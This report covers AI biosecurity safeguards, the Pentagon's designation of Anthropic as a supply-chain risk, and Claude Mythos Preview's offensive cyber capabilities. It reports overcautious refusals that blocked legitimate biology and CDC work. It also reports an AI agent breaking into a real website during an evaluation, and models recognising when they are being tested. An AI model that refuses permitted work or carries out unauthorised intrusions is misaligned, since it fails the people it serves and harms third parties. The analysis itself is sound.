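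In 2026, Anthropic concluded that its most capable models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. One of these was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic sold to the public with stronger safeguards as Claude Fable 5. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, is more capable but also falls short of CB-2, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic based this conclusion on automated tests, experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, and an exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists to see whether the model could match human experts.

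Assessors can test CB-1 with beginners and harmless substitutes. For CB-2, they rely much more on what experts infer from related tasks, because they cannot safely build a novel weapon to find out whether a model helps. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how far Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 in numerical terms.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) nevertheless describes a considerable danger below that level. The company says Fable 5 could give a malicious user help that is not available anywhere else. To check this claim about marginal risk, outsiders would need comparable tests of other companies' models.

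### Biological design tools and their data

Most studies have tested language models, but the tools that raise the most concern about new pathogens are trained directly on biological data. The Arc Institute, Stanford and other partners released one of the largest, Evo 2, in February 2025. It was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and can predict the effects of genetic changes or generate new sequences.

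Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and, by the formula for training compute, took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations to train. That is 22 times the threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order, but the order was no longer in force when the model came out. The model is also below the EU's general threshold.

Evo 2's training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, so the model performed poorly on those viruses, as its developers intended. This limited misuse without any need to vet users, but it also made the model less useful for developing vaccines. Because the model's weights are public, other researchers were later able to recover part of the missing ability through further training.

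*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a March 2025 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, concluded that existing AI design tools could design simpler biological molecules, including toxins, and suggest changes to known pathogens, but could not design an entirely new virus, partly because suitable training data were scarce. It recommended monitoring whether such data became available.

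Within months, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 worked in the laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* calls this a first. The result weakens the National Academies' conclusion, though less than it may seem to, because the researchers started from a well-studied bacteriophage. A virus that infects people has to do much more, including getting past an immune system.

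Some researchers want governments to control access to the missing data. In February 2026, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues proposed in Science that governments sort biological data into five levels. Most data would remain open. The strictest controls would apply to new data that link the genetics of dangerous viruses to properties such as how easily they spread. Approved researchers would work with these data in secure computing environments.

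As with computer chips, the argument for controlling biological data is that relatively few places can produce them, because the work takes specialised laboratories and a lot of money. The main difficulty is that nobody can recall published data, and any restriction would also affect research on vaccines and treatments. Officials would have to judge which new results were dangerous before anyone knew what a future model could learn from them.

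Another approach is to control the step from a computer design to a physical organism, which an attacker still has to complete whether they use design tools or language models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Biothreats & Biosecurity* notes that in late 2026 the United States introduced new rules for ordering synthetic DNA. Such rules can work even if the attacker used an open-weight model that no company monitors, but they depend on suppliers recognising dangerous orders.

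The line between language models and protein-design tools is also becoming less clear. In *2025 in Review*, SecureBio reported that language models acting as agents could operate these tools, though inconsistently. By September 2026, Anthropic said that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 had designed with such tools attached to their intended targets, in tests by two outside organisations. The usual rate in protein design is 10% to 15%. This was drug research, and success with a single protein doesn't imply an ability to design a virus. But the results suggest that language models may increasingly let less experienced users operate tools that once required specialist training.

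### Legitimate questions that models refuse

Safeguards in biology affect many harmless users because legitimate and dangerous work overlap. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. David Kainer, a computational biologist at the University of Queensland, points out in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* that malicious and ordinary research often use very similar methods of analysis, so excessive restrictions could hold back useful work.

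When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology, much as it set the model's cyber safeguards to stop many harmless requests. Blocked questions went to a less capable Claude model. This affected students, patients and doctors as well as virologists. Anthropic acknowledged that the block would frustrate legitimate users but said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

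Anthropic then rewrote the rules used to train its classifier, asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback, and retrained the classifier. The company said in August that the change cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. This mostly benefited students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Anthropic still blocked questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and admitted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

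The 85% reduction also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic said it had checked that the classifier would generally still catch harmful requests and research with both legitimate and harmful uses, but its announcement gave no error rate. So outsiders cannot tell whether the company removed unnecessary restrictions or accepted more risk.

Developers have turned to vetting professional biologists to give them wider access. OpenAI plans to expand access for qualified people working on defences against biological threats. Anthropic created a Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, which lets approved researchers use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions on biology. Under this approach, developers judge the person asking instead of each question, which suits research where the same question can have good or bad purposes. It also creates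 new risks, since an impostor might pass the checks or an approved scientist might misuse the model.

Vetting also excludes people for reasons unrelated to their research. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, only selected US organisations could use it, although the company said it was working with the government to include foreign partners. Biologists elsewhere could use only weaker Claude models, competitors' models, or open-weight models whose safeguards they could remove.

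## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision. This led to a dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In March 2026 the department declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems.

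Anthropic considered these uses too dangerous for current models. The Pentagon thought the danger was a supplier that restricted lawful military operations. Two federal courts examined largely the same evidence and reached opposite results.

### From a contract dispute to a designation

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute and relies mostly on undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

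Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were only contractual, since Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

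| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Secretary Pete Hegseth orders that every Pentagon AI contract allow "any lawful use" |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and sets a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses the Pentagon's terms |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the designation |
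| 2 March | Under Secretary Emil Michael writes a four-page risk assessment |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal determination |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the letter |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |

At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then threatened either to designate the company a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated it as essential to national security and compelled it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied both that Claude was too risky to use and that the military could not do without it. A defender of Hegseth could answer that both threats reflect a worry that the military had come to depend on a product whose maker could set conditions.

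At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media. About an hour later, Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

### Two statutes with different definitions

The Pentagon relied on two laws. The older one is known as Section 3252. Congress passed it in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry left military systems open to tampering. The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Pentagon instructions from 2012 gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of adversaries.

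The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A company can challenge a FASCSA order only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It has 60 days to do so, according to Hickey (2026) in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

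| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful (25 September 2026) |
| Latest known status | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Before using Section 3252, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary responsible for intelligence. FASCSA normally requires the agency to notify the supplier and let it respond first.

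A designation keeps the supplier out of certain defence contracts and subcontracts but does not stop it from selling to the public. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for his wider boycott. MeriTalk reported that, after the first court rulings, defence contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. According to Mondaq, they have to remove it only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

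Even so, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military operates, within the law. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control did not belong to "a tech company" and that the military needed full access to any model in its sensitive systems. This argument has force because voters cannot remove a company's executives or change its usage policy.

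The argument about dependence is that a model might refuse to work when lives depend on it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Government lawyers added that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

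These incidents do not show intent to sabotage. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The phone call is better evidence of a practical problem, because a commander could hardly wait for a company's permission during a battle. But Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it could not accept the terms.

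Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, it said that a model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

A developer can credibly claim to know how its own model fails, although Amodei's emails, as the order describes them, cited training and testing without giving a failure rate. But the claim that the law is out of date is a political judgement, on which Anthropic has no more authority than anyone else.

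Both sides based their arguments on the unpredictability of language models. Anthropic saw it as a reason to keep people in control of lethal force, while the Pentagon saw it as a reason to distrust the supplier, because hidden changes would be hard to find. But other companies' models are opaque too, so the added risk of choosing Claude depended almost entirely on whether Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to abuse its position.

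### How competitors responded

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. It said publicly that the Pentagon should not have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

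In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". OpenAI's stated limits resembled Anthropic's, so it mattered whether they were binding. If they were, the Pentagon had accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic. If they only repeated existing law, which the government can change or reinterpret, OpenAI had conceded the main point.

Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Industry associations such as TechNet also filed briefs. Competitors could gain Anthropic's military contracts, but they also had reason to fear similar treatment in later negotiations.

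### The California court's ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

Michael's risk assessment had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's staff said in sworn statements that a deployed model does not change, and that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The government produced no evidence against this and dropped the claim.

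The government argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install new versions, that it had not shown why its tests would miss such changes, and that many other technology suppliers could try the same thing. Lin may be too confident in testing, since frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. But the government had to support its own claim, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model, which left "trust" as the only factor specific to Anthropic.

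Lin also concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael had written that the risk grew when the company began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He finished his assessment one business day after Hegseth announced its conclusion.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly, and that it had kept negotiating after the company's public statements. But on 4 March, after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". A new contract could have resolved a dispute over usage limits, but it would not have made Anthropic safe to use if the company was likely to commit sabotage. The email therefore considerably weakens the sabotage explanation, though it is consistent with wanting either to punish Anthropic or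 to force it to accept the Pentagon's terms.

Lin found other violations. Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its position openly. The regulations assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it. Neither Hegseth nor his staff had recorded which less intrusive measures they considered. Anthropic had no chance to correct Michael's technical mistakes because it first saw his reasons during the lawsuit.

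The government's later behaviour also weakened the case for the designation. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Relations later worsened, and some observers saw the June 2026 export order against two other Claude models as a continuation of the dispute.

Lin granted only part of what Anthropic asked for. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude through ordinary procurement.

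### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The separate FASCSA case went to three appeals judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. On 8 April they refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's access to AI during the war with Iran.

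Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing on 19 May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, cited a "very real prospect of new red lines". She said the Pentagon had chosen a designation over milder measures because it had to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that the Pentagon could simply stop doing business with the company. Anthropic had also pointed out that the government wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. The Pentagon may have needed that time to replace a system it already relied on, but Anthropic could also have used that time to respond.

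On 25 September, Katsas and Rao upheld the designation and Henderson dissented. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour. Because FASCSA refers to "any person", the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent. Henderson thought that FASCSA requires malicious intent, as Section 3252 does.

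According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates that changed its behaviour. The ruling did not depend on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. The judges also relied on Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation and on the refusals at the CDC, even though Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. Lin had examined the same incidents and found that they gave no reason to expect sabotage.

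The two courts disagreed most directly about retaliation. The D.C. Circuit found no connection between the FASCSA order and Anthropic's public advocacy, and concluded that the company's refusal of a contract term had prompted the order. The timing supports this view, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the government acted only after the refusal. But the timing does not explain why Michael listed Anthropic's statements to the press among the things that made the company riskier.

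The majority also held that the Pentagon had shown that milder measures were unavailable, and that its failure to give Anthropic the required notice was a harmless error. The government abandoned Michael's main technical claim once Anthropic could answer it, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the error was harmless.

This reading of FASCSA could cover many companies, because every AI developer trains its models and can offer updates, and most set some limits on use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

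On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A Trump-aligned think tank urged the court to refuse, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance.

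In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, and none had been reported by the start of December. The FASCSA order remained in force, while Lin's injunction still blocked the Section 3252 designation and the government-wide ban.

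### What judges can test

Judges can test a threat assessment most effectively when it contains a specific factual claim. Engineers could check the government's claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, and the government withdrew the claim after they did. Judges can also decide whether the alleged threat meets the legal definition, whether officials followed the required steps, and whether the stated reason was the real one.

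A prediction that a company may misuse its position is hard to check. Lin demanded a concrete reason to suspect sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit accepted a concern it considered reasonable. Neither required the Pentagon to estimate how likely sabotage was.

Seventeen former national security officials proposed a more demanding standard in a brief supporting Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they said the government should identify a specific threat, assess its consequences, consider alternatives and record its reasoning before acting. Judges could enforce this standard without choosing the military's suppliers or deciding how much risk the military should accept, which are decisions for the executive.

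Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to select targets. Even if Anthropic wins its appeal, the Pentagon can buy models to select targets from a company that accepts its terms.

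## Claude Mythos Preview and the claim that it was too dangerous to release

On 7 April 2026, while the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic was a security risk, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said this general-purpose model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it would not sell the model to the public. Critics suspected that the warning was a sales pitch, as they had when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019. But Anthropic's claims about software flaws were easier to check than OpenAI's predictions about disinformation, because other people could examine the code.

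### The announcement and its terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a working method of taking advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

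Anthropic described flaws in three software projects, all of which the maintainers had already fixed. OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. The video software FFmpeg had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

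Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon and wanted defenders to repair important software first. It therefore gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, who would use it to search their own software and open-source code for flaws. Eleven outside organisations joined at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others received access. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that about 150 more from over 15 countries joined later.

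The company promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model. Anthropic said it eventually wanted to sell models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. Independent developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction in a reaction published the same day, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

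### Attacks on simulated networks

UK AISI tested the model soon after the announcement. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

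The 32-step company network is a harder test, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

Anterola and colleagues cite a rate of 6 in 10, which comes from a later version of Mythos Preview that AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described in May. That version also finished a second network, built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed to finish it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, one more than in April.

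Ten attempts each are too few to show whether one company's model is better than the other's. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good and finished nine of 20 attempts between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

The simulated network is also easier to attack than many real ones. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start, nobody watches for intruders, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, poorly defended networks once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

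A hypothetical example shows how much defenders could lower the success rate. If they had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps, the attacker would avoid being stopped only 0.95^32, or about 19%, of the time. A model that finishes 60% of its attempts on an undefended network would then finish about 12%. The real figure could be higher, since a model with a reason to avoid alarms might set off fewer of them. Even 12% would be worrying if an attacker could run the model against thousands of companies.

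According to AISI, its networks still had no active defenders in July. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a more realistic test by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. The firm set 18 models against a defended company network and scored them from the network's logs instead of the models' own reports. With a stolen employee password, Mythos took control of the network on every attempt. It was also the only model to break in without one. It scored 80 on the firm's index, and the runner-up, Grok 4.5, scored 49.

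Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet 5, which had scored only 13, software that connected it to hacking tools and kept it on task. With that software, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos. The result supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos was unusually capable on its own, but it suggests that restricting one model does not keep the capability scarce for long. Booz Allen had a commercial reason to sound alarmed, since it released the index together with a product for stopping AI attacks.

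In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Booz Allen cites this as the first real attack in which an AI completed every stage. The attack involved OpenAI's models, so it provides little evidence about Mythos Preview, but it makes results from simulated networks harder to dismiss as irrelevant.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

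The most convincing early evidence from outside Anthropic came from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's statement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026).

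Mozilla had little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own browser. Still, the twelvefold increase is an imperfect comparison of the models. The Firefox team had gained experience with such tools by the second search, although the first search had also left fewer flaws to find. Outsiders also have difficulty judging how serious the 271 flaws were. *Firefox zero day* notes that Mozilla credited Mythos Preview by name for only three entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

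Anthropic also used the model to search for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. The company sends some of the possible flaws to outside security firms, which try to reproduce them, and then reports the confirmed ones to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software. Openwall (2026) recorded the number of reports and fixes on 22 May, and Anthropic's public dashboard gives the figures for 2 November.

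| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The November figures cover all Claude models, so not every flaw can be attributed to Mythos Preview. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 94% real. But Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

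In its May update, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it, and that period had barely begun. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing the fixes, so Anthropic was probably undercounting patches. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and a few had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

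By November the first reason no longer applied to the early reports. At least 967 of the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May still had no known patch, since only 629 patches were known in total. Some may not have needed one, because Anthropic withdraws reports that turn out to be mistaken.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's records about five months after the launch. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical in severity, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. The records also listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202), even though Anthropic claimed 421 patches on its dashboard. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells competing information about vulnerabilities, but he accepts that AI is very useful for finding flaws.

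So most of the flaws appear to be real, but Claude seems to rate them as more dangerous than they are. The slow repairs also weaken the argument for restricting the model to give defenders a head start, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. When Anthropic began selling the more capable Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws the company had reported. By then, Anthropic was relying mainly on Fable 5's safeguards to prevent attacks.

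### Was Mythos Preview on trend?

Some sceptics argued that Mythos Preview was merely the next step in steady progress. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic and OpenAI helped found, took a similar view of the latest models in testimony. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* cites a forecast from early 2025 that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The forecast was roughly right, but fixing ordinary bugs is a different task from breaking into computers. AI companies also have reason to describe their progress in ways that alarm legislators less.

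AISI's cyber data fit the claim less well. AISI estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measuring length by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

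Even if Mythos Preview had been exactly on trend, it could still have been dangerous. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of task models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year, so models can pass a capability threshold through steady growth alone.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is a better argument for the sceptics. OpenAI was already selling that model to the public, so releasing Mythos would add risk only through abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a former penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems), finds that the gap between the models depends on the task. The two performed similarly on general hacking tests, and GPT-5.5 was cheaper to run.

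Mythos Preview did much better at turning flaws into exploits. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview achieved the most severe kind of takeover on 16 to 18 of them, while GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. Anthropic supported the benchmark's development, so it isn't fully independent. But XBOW, a security company, also found in its own tests that Mythos Preview was substantially better at spotting possible flaws in source code.

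On this evidence, Mythos Preview added little to the risk that a criminal would take over a small, neglected network, but much more to the risk that someone would build a new exploit for widely used software.

### Finding a flaw and confirming one

AISLE, a start-up that sells AI tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, ran the test that sceptics cited most often. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the security expert Bruce Schneier both referred to it. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort describes how the company gave small or cheap models the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised.

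All eight models recognised a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight fully explained it. The prompt for that test also told the models which part of the program's arithmetic to consider.

Fort acknowledged that this did not show small models could discover and exploit the flaws on their own. Someone who already knows where a flaw is can give a model a few dozen lines of code, but finding an unknown flaw may require searching millions of lines. The search also requires a model that does not report flaws in sound code.

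The small models did poorly at that. After a reader raised the issue, AISLE gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and they wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 attempts. In a program with ten flawed functions out of 10,000, a model that flagged all ten and two-thirds of the sound ones would be right once in 667 alarms. The error rate on ordinary code would probably be lower, because the repaired function closely resembled the flawed one, but a search of a whole program would still produce many false alarms.

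Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five other models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the same two flaws, with eight attempts per model. Given the whole file, none found either flaw reliably. GPT-5.4 did best on the FreeBSD flaw, picking out the right function and part of the mechanism twice. When given only the relevant function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recognised how the FreeBSD flaw worked every time. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the relevant code. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, concluded that models do better when conventional software first narrows down the code.

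AISLE responded with an actual search. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that ran a cheap OpenAI model over about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The scan produced hundreds of suspected flaws. Reviewers examined the 30 to 40 most promising with help from AI coding assistants and found several real bugs, including a memory error that was about 26 years old. All of AISLE's work on the weekend of the scan cost less than $100 in model usage fees.

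This answers much of the objection about searching. Cheap models can find unknown bugs if people or better models check the results. But AISLE had written its prompts for one common family of errors, and Fort expected the tool to miss more complex flaws, including many that AISLE's main system had found. FreeBSD had not yet decided how serious the old bug was. AISLE did not report finding the harder OpenBSD flaw this way or building working exploits.

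The Next Web's account of Booz Allen's tests points to a similar limit. The firm tested the models on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library and said that only Mythos understood the flaw well enough to exploit it. The same report also gave every model a score of zero on that test and did not explain the contradiction.

AISLE's results make the restriction look less useful, since attackers could already search for flaws with cheap models, but they don't make the danger look smaller. If a $100 scan can find a decades-old bug in an operating system, criminals can pay for one too.

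### Alarm as advertising

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, called Mythos Preview "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". He had expected the model to find a long list of flaws in curl's code. According to Garrity, of the five it reported, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. Other AI tools had earlier found a dozen or more vulnerabilities in curl, though Stenberg accepted that those may have been easier to find. Curl is one of the most thoroughly checked open-source programs, so the model's results there are a poor guide to how it performs on a browser or an operating system.

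Schneier made the same charge more broadly in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project "a fantastic PR move" and complaining that Anthropic asked people to trust it without releasing details. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, dismissed the "drama", according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. Some critics had interests of their own. AISLE competes with Anthropic in finding flaws, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* notes that Schneier apparently advises AISLE.

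Anthropic clearly stood to gain from telling large companies that its best model was extraordinarily capable and giving many of them a free trial of an expensive product. But the company gave up immediate sales to everyone else. Warning that a model is dangerous can also lead governments to restrict the company's products, and the US government ordered export controls on two later Claude models in June 2026.

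A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but it does not show that the claim is false. Anthropic made some checking possible by publishing a cryptographic hash for each finding it planned to report. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one letter of the text produces a different code. When Anthropic publishes a finding, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the description hasn't changed. The hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, so security firms and maintainers still have to check that.

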